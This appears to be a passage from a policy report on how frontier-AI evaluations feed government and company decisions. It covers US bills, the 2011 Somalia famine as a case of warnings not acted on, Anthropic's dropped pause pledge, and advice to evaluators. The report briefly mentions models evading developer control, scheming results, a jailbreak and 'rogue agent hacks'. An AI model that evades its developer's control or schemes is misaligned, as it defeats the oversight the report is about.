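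The government has since asked for more testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The auditors should produce more evidence, but someone will still have to decide what to do with it.

### What evidence would let Congress's bills block a model

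By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in what the government would need to know before blocking a model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system. Independent organizations would check advanced models, and a company could not release one without approval. The government would not have to prove that a model was dangerous to keep it off the market.

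The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In an emergency, the government could also stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

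The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organizations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it, though Obernolte is not formally on the new version. The July text defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). That version would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances. But it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill.

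Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. It uses the same numbers as the July bill but requires the risk to be "foreseeable" and "imminent", and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, and the government would then have to convince a court. The companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

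The last column below is an inference from how each proposal works:

| Proposal | Who tests | What lets the government block a model | What happens if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | The model lacks approval | The model probably waits |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The model fails a federal standard or seems unacceptably dangerous | The commerce secretary decides |
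| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | The government considers the model dangerous, without a binding standard to compare it with | The model probably goes on sale |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators | The government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | The model goes on sale |

The word "imminent" would matter a lot in biology. If evaluators found that a model gives well-resourced teams substantial help with a novel weapon, an attack might still take such a team years, and nobody may know whether any team is trying. The risk could be serious enough for a company to hold the model back and still not be imminent. Imminence would be easier to show in cybersecurity, because someone could use a model like GPT-6 Astra to break into a computer on the day they got access.

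Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The withdrawal of Fable 5 makes this plausible, since the Commerce Department did not have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. But having to convince a court would also make it much harder for a government to punish a company for political reasons.

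Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, the strictest bill, would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In June 2025, 18 months before December 2026, OpenAI had not yet released its first model treated as High in biology. Standards written for current models could easily be out of date when they take effect.

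The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a bill requiring testing before release has real force only if the responsible agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that with only about five frontier companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. This favors the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided the government can hire enough qualified testers, who are scarce.

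### Whether to wait for better evidence

The drafting reflects a disagreement about how much a government should know before it restricts a model. Singer and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but the harm may come while they wait.

Governments have good reasons to wait before legislating, which critics sometimes underrate. Anthropic dropped the specific tests in its first safety framework after only a year. A legislature that had put those tests into a statute might have been stuck with them for years, because laws are slower to change than company policies. Early evidence can also be misleading. Legislators who relied on how much AI helped novices write virus protocols would have expected a much bigger effect than the laboratory trial found.

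A mistaken restriction also does harm. Stratfor warned in June that limits on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that companies already share models with government testers voluntarily, and could agree to do so a few weeks before each release. It predicts that any legal chokepoint "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration.

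The events of June support this fear but not the proposed solution. The administration took two models off the market without any new law, and nothing in the voluntary arrangements prevented it. A statute that required published reasons and a quick hearing might have constrained officials more than the status quo did.

Those who favor acting sooner reply that requiring proof helps whoever benefits from delay. Cigarette makers spent decades calling for more research while funding efforts to cast doubt on existing research. The same thing can happen with AI even if companies are less cynical, because they control the models, the logs and much of the testing. If a regulator can act only on proof, a company that tests less is safer from regulation than one that tests thoroughly. Officials can also spend a long time just asking for the evidence, as Casar's exchange with Anthropic shows.

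For some dangers, convincing evidence may also arrive too late. Governments can learn from small cyberattacks before a large one, but an engineered pandemic may have no small version. A legislature that wanted compelling evidence of biological risk before requiring filters like those on Claude Opus 4 would still have been waiting more than nine months later, while the companies' models kept improving.

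California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accepted parts of both arguments. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safeguards and outside audits before release, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and set up a state board to oversee them. In his veto message, Newsom emphasized the need for evidence but added that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", as quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). SB 53 followed a year later, partly to produce the evidence needed for future laws.

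People on both sides can support a law like that. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should at least have and publish safety frameworks. The remaining disagreement is about what should happen to models released while evidence is still being gathered, a decision SB 53 leaves to the companies.

A government can require stronger evidence for some measures than for others. A well-founded concern should be enough to justify requiring filters on a narrow range of biological questions, because the filters barely affect most customers and a regulator can lift the requirement if a later trial shows that it was unnecessary. Withdrawing a model that businesses already rely on should require much stronger evidence.

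One option in the policy proposal Anthropic published in June is useful for the cases in between. It would let an agency act if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on. The agency could also act if the company had not completed the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access to do the job properly. It could seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem.

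Regulators can prove that an evaluation was incomplete much more easily than they can prove that a model is dangerous. For example, Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 for lack of time. That was good evidence that the evaluation was incomplete, but weak evidence that the model was dangerous. If incomplete evaluations delayed launches, companies would have a reason to give evaluators more time. But a company could still give evaluators everything they asked for, get an inconclusive answer and release a dangerous model.

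Emergencies need a different rule because an attack could happen before a court rules. In its proposal, Anthropic suggests letting an agency impose a temporary restriction that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department could still have acted on June 12 because of a jailbreak report. It would then have had to show a judge what the jailbreak let people do with Fable 5, and Anthropic could have presented its own test results in response.

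## Telling a poor report from a lack of will to act

People who have good evidence, the power to act and plenty of time may still do nothing. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) reports that a famine killed an estimated 258,000 people in southern Somalia in 2011, after 11 months of increasingly urgent warnings. Donor governments sent much of the aid only after the United Nations had declared a famine. Their delay suggests that clearer AI evaluations might not change much either.

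### A year of warnings

Most of the warnings came from FEWS NET, a famine early-warning network funded by the US government, and a UN food security unit for Somalia. Between August 2010 and July 2011 they published 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings (Bailey, 2012, *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*). Most of the warnings below come from the chronology in *2011 famine in South Somalia*, by Nur, Busili and colleagues, who were analysts at the UN unit.

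| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | FEWS NET warned that a La Niña could damage the harvest due in February. |
| November 2010 | FEWS NET advised supporting people's livelihoods before the drought took hold. |
| January 2011 | The UN unit reported failed crops and a severe water shortage. |
| March 2011 | FEWS NET warned of famine in parts of southern Somalia if the next rains failed. |
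| May 2011 | FEWS NET reported that the April rains had been poor. |
| July 20, 2011 | The UN declared famine in two regions. Donors had given $309 million since the start of the year. |
| August 20, 2011 | Donors had given $625 million. |

The March warning was specific. FEWS NET predicted that child deaths would rise significantly in the worst case. *A Dangerous Delay* (Hillier and Dempsey, 2012) reports that humanitarian agencies were advised to begin large-scale planning immediately. But donors did not noticeably speed up their funding, and the agencies did not ask for more. After famine was declared, donors gave more in one month than they had in the previous seven. By then deaths had probably already peaked, according to *Facing famine*, a study of how Somalis lived through the famine.

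### The argument from incentives

Someone who thinks that clearer reports are beside the point could argue as follows:

1. The people in charge received the warning and understood it.
2. They could have acted on it.
3. Acting early would have cost them more than waiting.
4. A clearer warning would not have changed those costs.
5. Therefore a clearer warning would not have changed their decision.

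After 50 briefings, the donors had certainly received the warnings and seem to have understood them, but some could not use them. One donor told Bailey that a FEWS NET warning in February was "not useful to unlock resources", and someone who worked on the warnings recalled that donors cared only about total deaths. Hillier and Dempsey describe staff in the region who raised the alarm early in 2011 but could not persuade superiors who wanted hard data instead of forecasts. These are complaints about how usable the warnings were, but a donor who waits for a death count has also chosen a standard of evidence that rules out acting early.

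It is less clear whether donors and agencies could have acted. The World Food Programme had left the area in January 2010 after attacks on its staff, and al Shabaab, the Islamist group in control there, then banned it. Under American law, aid workers faced up to 15 years in prison if their supplies reached al Shabaab. However, the Red Cross and several Islamic charities kept working in the area, and the US government partly relaxed its restrictions after the UN declared a famine. So donor governments had created some of the obstacles and could remove them.

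The strongest evidence is about what decision-makers stood to lose by acting. Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and early-warning organizations. Officials expected blame if they spent money on a crisis that never came, and little credit for preventing one, much like the American water managers. Their governments also cared more about keeping aid away from al Shabaab than about preventing a famine. Aid funding for the area fell by half between 2008 and 2011, and the agencies didn't ask for more because they thought donors would refuse.

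Acting early in a drought would have cost the aid budget much less than an emergency response. Bailey cites estimates of $85 million versus $257 million for the Wajir district of Kenya, and $209 million versus $1,614 million for southern Ethiopia. If early action made the emergency response unnecessary, the cost-loss rule would favor it whenever the chance of a crisis was above 33% in Wajir or 13% in southern Ethiopia, but an official worried about losing their job would have wanted a much higher chance before acting.

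The claim that a clearer warning would have changed nothing is the hardest to support. The famine declaration gave donors the figures on deaths and malnutrition that they had wanted, but it also put Somalia in the news and made inaction embarrassing. Nobody can tell how much of the new money came from better information and how much from embarrassment.

The same drought hit Kenya and Ethiopia, where al Shabaab was not in charge, and aid came late there too, so counter-terrorism can't be the whole explanation. Donors had been slow to respond to a food crisis in Ethiopia in 2000, but they responded faster and more generously to another in 2003, after Ethiopia had become an important ally against terrorism. The two crises differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that politics mattered.

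Some of the delay came from how agencies handled warnings, rather than from weak warnings or a lack of will. In some agencies, staff forwarded warnings by email to managers who might get 100 messages a day, and nobody knew who was supposed to decide. One interviewee could find no record of whether anyone had made a decision.

Incentives probably explain more of the delay than the quality of the warnings does, though not everyone who reached this conclusion was neutral. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) concludes that without incentives for early action, preventable emergencies are likely to persist however good the warnings are. FEWS NET produces warnings itself, so it has an obvious reason to think this. Bailey helped write both of the main accounts that stress politics.

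The same case would be harder to make about an AI company. The famine showed that the warnings were right, but an executive who ignores an evaluation may sincerely doubt it, and later events may never show whether it was correct.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

The best-known argument for not acting on an AI evaluation is about competition. When Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026, it argued that the danger to the world depends on all the leading developers. If one pauses and the others don't, the others take the lead, and the company that paused has less influence and can do less safety research. If its rivals are less careful, the world may then be more dangerous than if nobody had paused. In its current policy, Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

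Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The promise was never absolute. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version went further and allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily see the promise as "binding ourselves to the mast".

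In its announcement, Anthropic blamed the change not only on competition but also on a political climate hostile to regulation and on test results too ambiguous to make a strong public case for action. The ambiguous results are a problem with the evidence. Clearer results might have helped Anthropic persuade governments and rivals to act, which would have made pausing less of a competitive disadvantage.

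One reply is that a pause would be more convincing than a written warning, because few companies would give up months of sales unless they believed their model was dangerous. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted other companies and governments to act. It expects a much weaker reaction to a risk report in which a company calls the danger unacceptable and releases the model anyway. Karnofsky doubts that a pause would have this effect at present. He thinks it would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals, and that a company close to winning a race is in a better position to propose calling it off.

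Another reply is Mowshowitz's point that a commitment is worth having only if a company sometimes keeps it when that hurts. Some outsiders concluded from Anthropic's new policy that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That conclusion goes too far, since Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and had made real efforts to meet its earlier promises about them. But other companies now have less reason to make a promise that Anthropic has withdrawn.

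Every company in the race can also make the competition argument. If they all accept it, none of them stops, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. GovAI accepts that this problem is real and concludes that Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's policy proposal in June went some way toward this.

GovAI's overall verdict is mixed. Its researchers at first disliked the new policy, mainly because dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favorably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They thought the company could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. Using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to understate the risk its model added, so they preferred that it drop the promise and be honest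 about why. They also valued the new risk reports, but noted that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

Events later in 2026 tested part of the competition argument. OpenAI had committed in its safety framework to pause development if a model reached the Critical level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In August the company disclosed its first safety pause. Anthropic said that month that it did not need one, but by September 2 it had also disclosed a temporary pause in some advanced training, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

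So a leading company can stop some of its work without a law that stops its rivals. OpenAI did not obviously lose its position, since a few weeks later it had more demand for GPT-6 Astra than it could meet. But these pauses were small. OpenAI continued its product work and most of its research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. Karnofsky was worried about a pause that might last years, which nobody has tried.

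Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in developing a model that could do the work of large research teams. The other is when all its competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic will then delay until it can do the same. Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether either situation applies. Outside evaluators who work with several companies could help by showing each company what precautions its rivals are taking.

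### When an alarming result helps to sell the model

A company may benefit from a frightening evaluation. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that striking results about a model's capabilities attract journalists and make the developer look impressive. A company that wants investors to believe it is close to human-level AI gains from a finding that its model can plan and scheme. It can encourage such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature in the system card.

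Leicht offers this as a political argument and does not measure the effect on sales. The argument seems most plausible in cybersecurity, where a model's ability to find unknown flaws makes it dangerous and also makes security teams want to buy it. A more vivid report could make executives both more cautious and more eager to launch. Anthropic, however, got good publicity from Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities and still restricted the model.

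Leicht is more worried about companies publishing alarming results and releasing the models anyway. If the results show serious danger, evaluators should call for the release to stop. If the results are only early signs of where the technology is heading, the alarm is exaggerated and people will discount the next warning. Either way, each release that causes no visible harm gives skeptics another reason to ignore evaluators.

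Leicht suggests that evaluators, or some neutral body, attach a recommendation to the results, from "don't release this at all" to releasing it without limits, and state whether the results concern the tested model or future ones. With a recommendation on record, outsiders could see whether a company had rejected the advice or never received any.

### Asking before the test

Evaluators can often tell whether they have a reporting problem or an incentive problem by asking the decision-maker before the test, "If you knew for certain that the model could do this, what would you do differently?" If the answer is "nothing" even when the evidence is assumed to be certain, a better report will not change the decision.

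They should then ask why, because different reasons call for different remedies. If some result would be enough, they should ask what the weakest such result is and compare it with what a test can show before the decision is due.

| The decision-maker's answer | What is wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing, because our rivals would overtake us." | Acting alone costs too much. | A rule or agreement that also covers the rivals |
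| "Nothing, because other people would suffer the harm." | The company doesn't count most of the loss. | Liability, or a regulator with the power to act |
| "Nothing, because we are already using our strongest safeguards." | Probably nothing | A different test, or none |
| "That isn't up to me." | The evaluators are asking the wrong person. | Finding or appointing someone who can decide |
| "I would delay, but only after a real attack." | No evaluation can supply that evidence. | A cheaper action that weaker evidence could justify |
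| "I would delay if beginners did twice as well with the model." | Perhaps only the planned test or report | A test that measures this and a report that states it |

Few executives will admit that they would ignore a proven danger, so evaluators shouldn't rely only on what executives say would make them act. They can also ask for an example of an earlier result that was strong enough to act on and check what the company did about it. If evaluators record the condition an executive states, an executive who later ignores a result that meets it has to explain what changed.

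A clearer report can still be useful when the decision-maker won't act on it, because other people may read it. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Managing Famine Risk in Africa*, a summary of Bailey's later work, concludes that governments will act earlier only if they expect political rewards for acting and penalties for failing to. Voters, employees and legislators can impose those penalties only if they know about the warning. When the decision-maker won't act, evaluators should write for these readers and measure success by whether the rules change.

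### A company that would not act

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on June 1. The chief executive thinks there is a 50% chance that the model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. If it could, the company expects to lose 8 units in lawsuits and lost customers, so the expected loss from launching on schedule is 4 units. A two-month delay to build better filters would prevent the whole loss, but it would cost 10 units because a rival is launching a similar model the week of June 1.

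The evaluators ask what the chief executive would do if the danger were certain. The answer is to launch, because a certain loss of 8 is still smaller than the cost of 10. Other changes would make the company delay, without any new evidence about the model:

| Change | Cost of delaying | Expected loss from launching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | Launch |
| A perfect report shows that the danger is real | 10 | 8 | Launch |
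| A rule makes the rival delay too | 2 | 4 | Delay |
| The law makes the company pay three times as much for the harm | 10 | 12 | Delay |
| The filters are almost ready, so the delay is short | 1 | 4 | Delay |

The numbers are invented, but they show why this company should not spend its money on a better evaluation. It could build its filters earlier next time, and the evaluators could take their findings to legislators, who can change the rule for both companies.

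### A company that needed a different test

A second company is deciding whether to let customers connect its model to laboratory software. Its head of safety has the authority to refuse, and says the company will refuse if the model at least doubles the share of beginners who complete a harmless laboratory task. Competitors don't offer the feature yet, so a delay would do the company little harm.

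The evaluators had planned to report only that the model scored 71% on a written biology test. The head of safety would have found nothing in the report about beginners in a laboratory and approved the feature. An outsider might have concluded that the company did not care.

Because the evaluators asked first, they can plan a trial instead. If about 30% of beginners complete the task without the model, the evaluators need roughly 42 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. The trial takes four weeks, and the decision is due in eight. The evaluators can then state on the first page of the report how many beginners finished with and without the model, and whether the share doubled.
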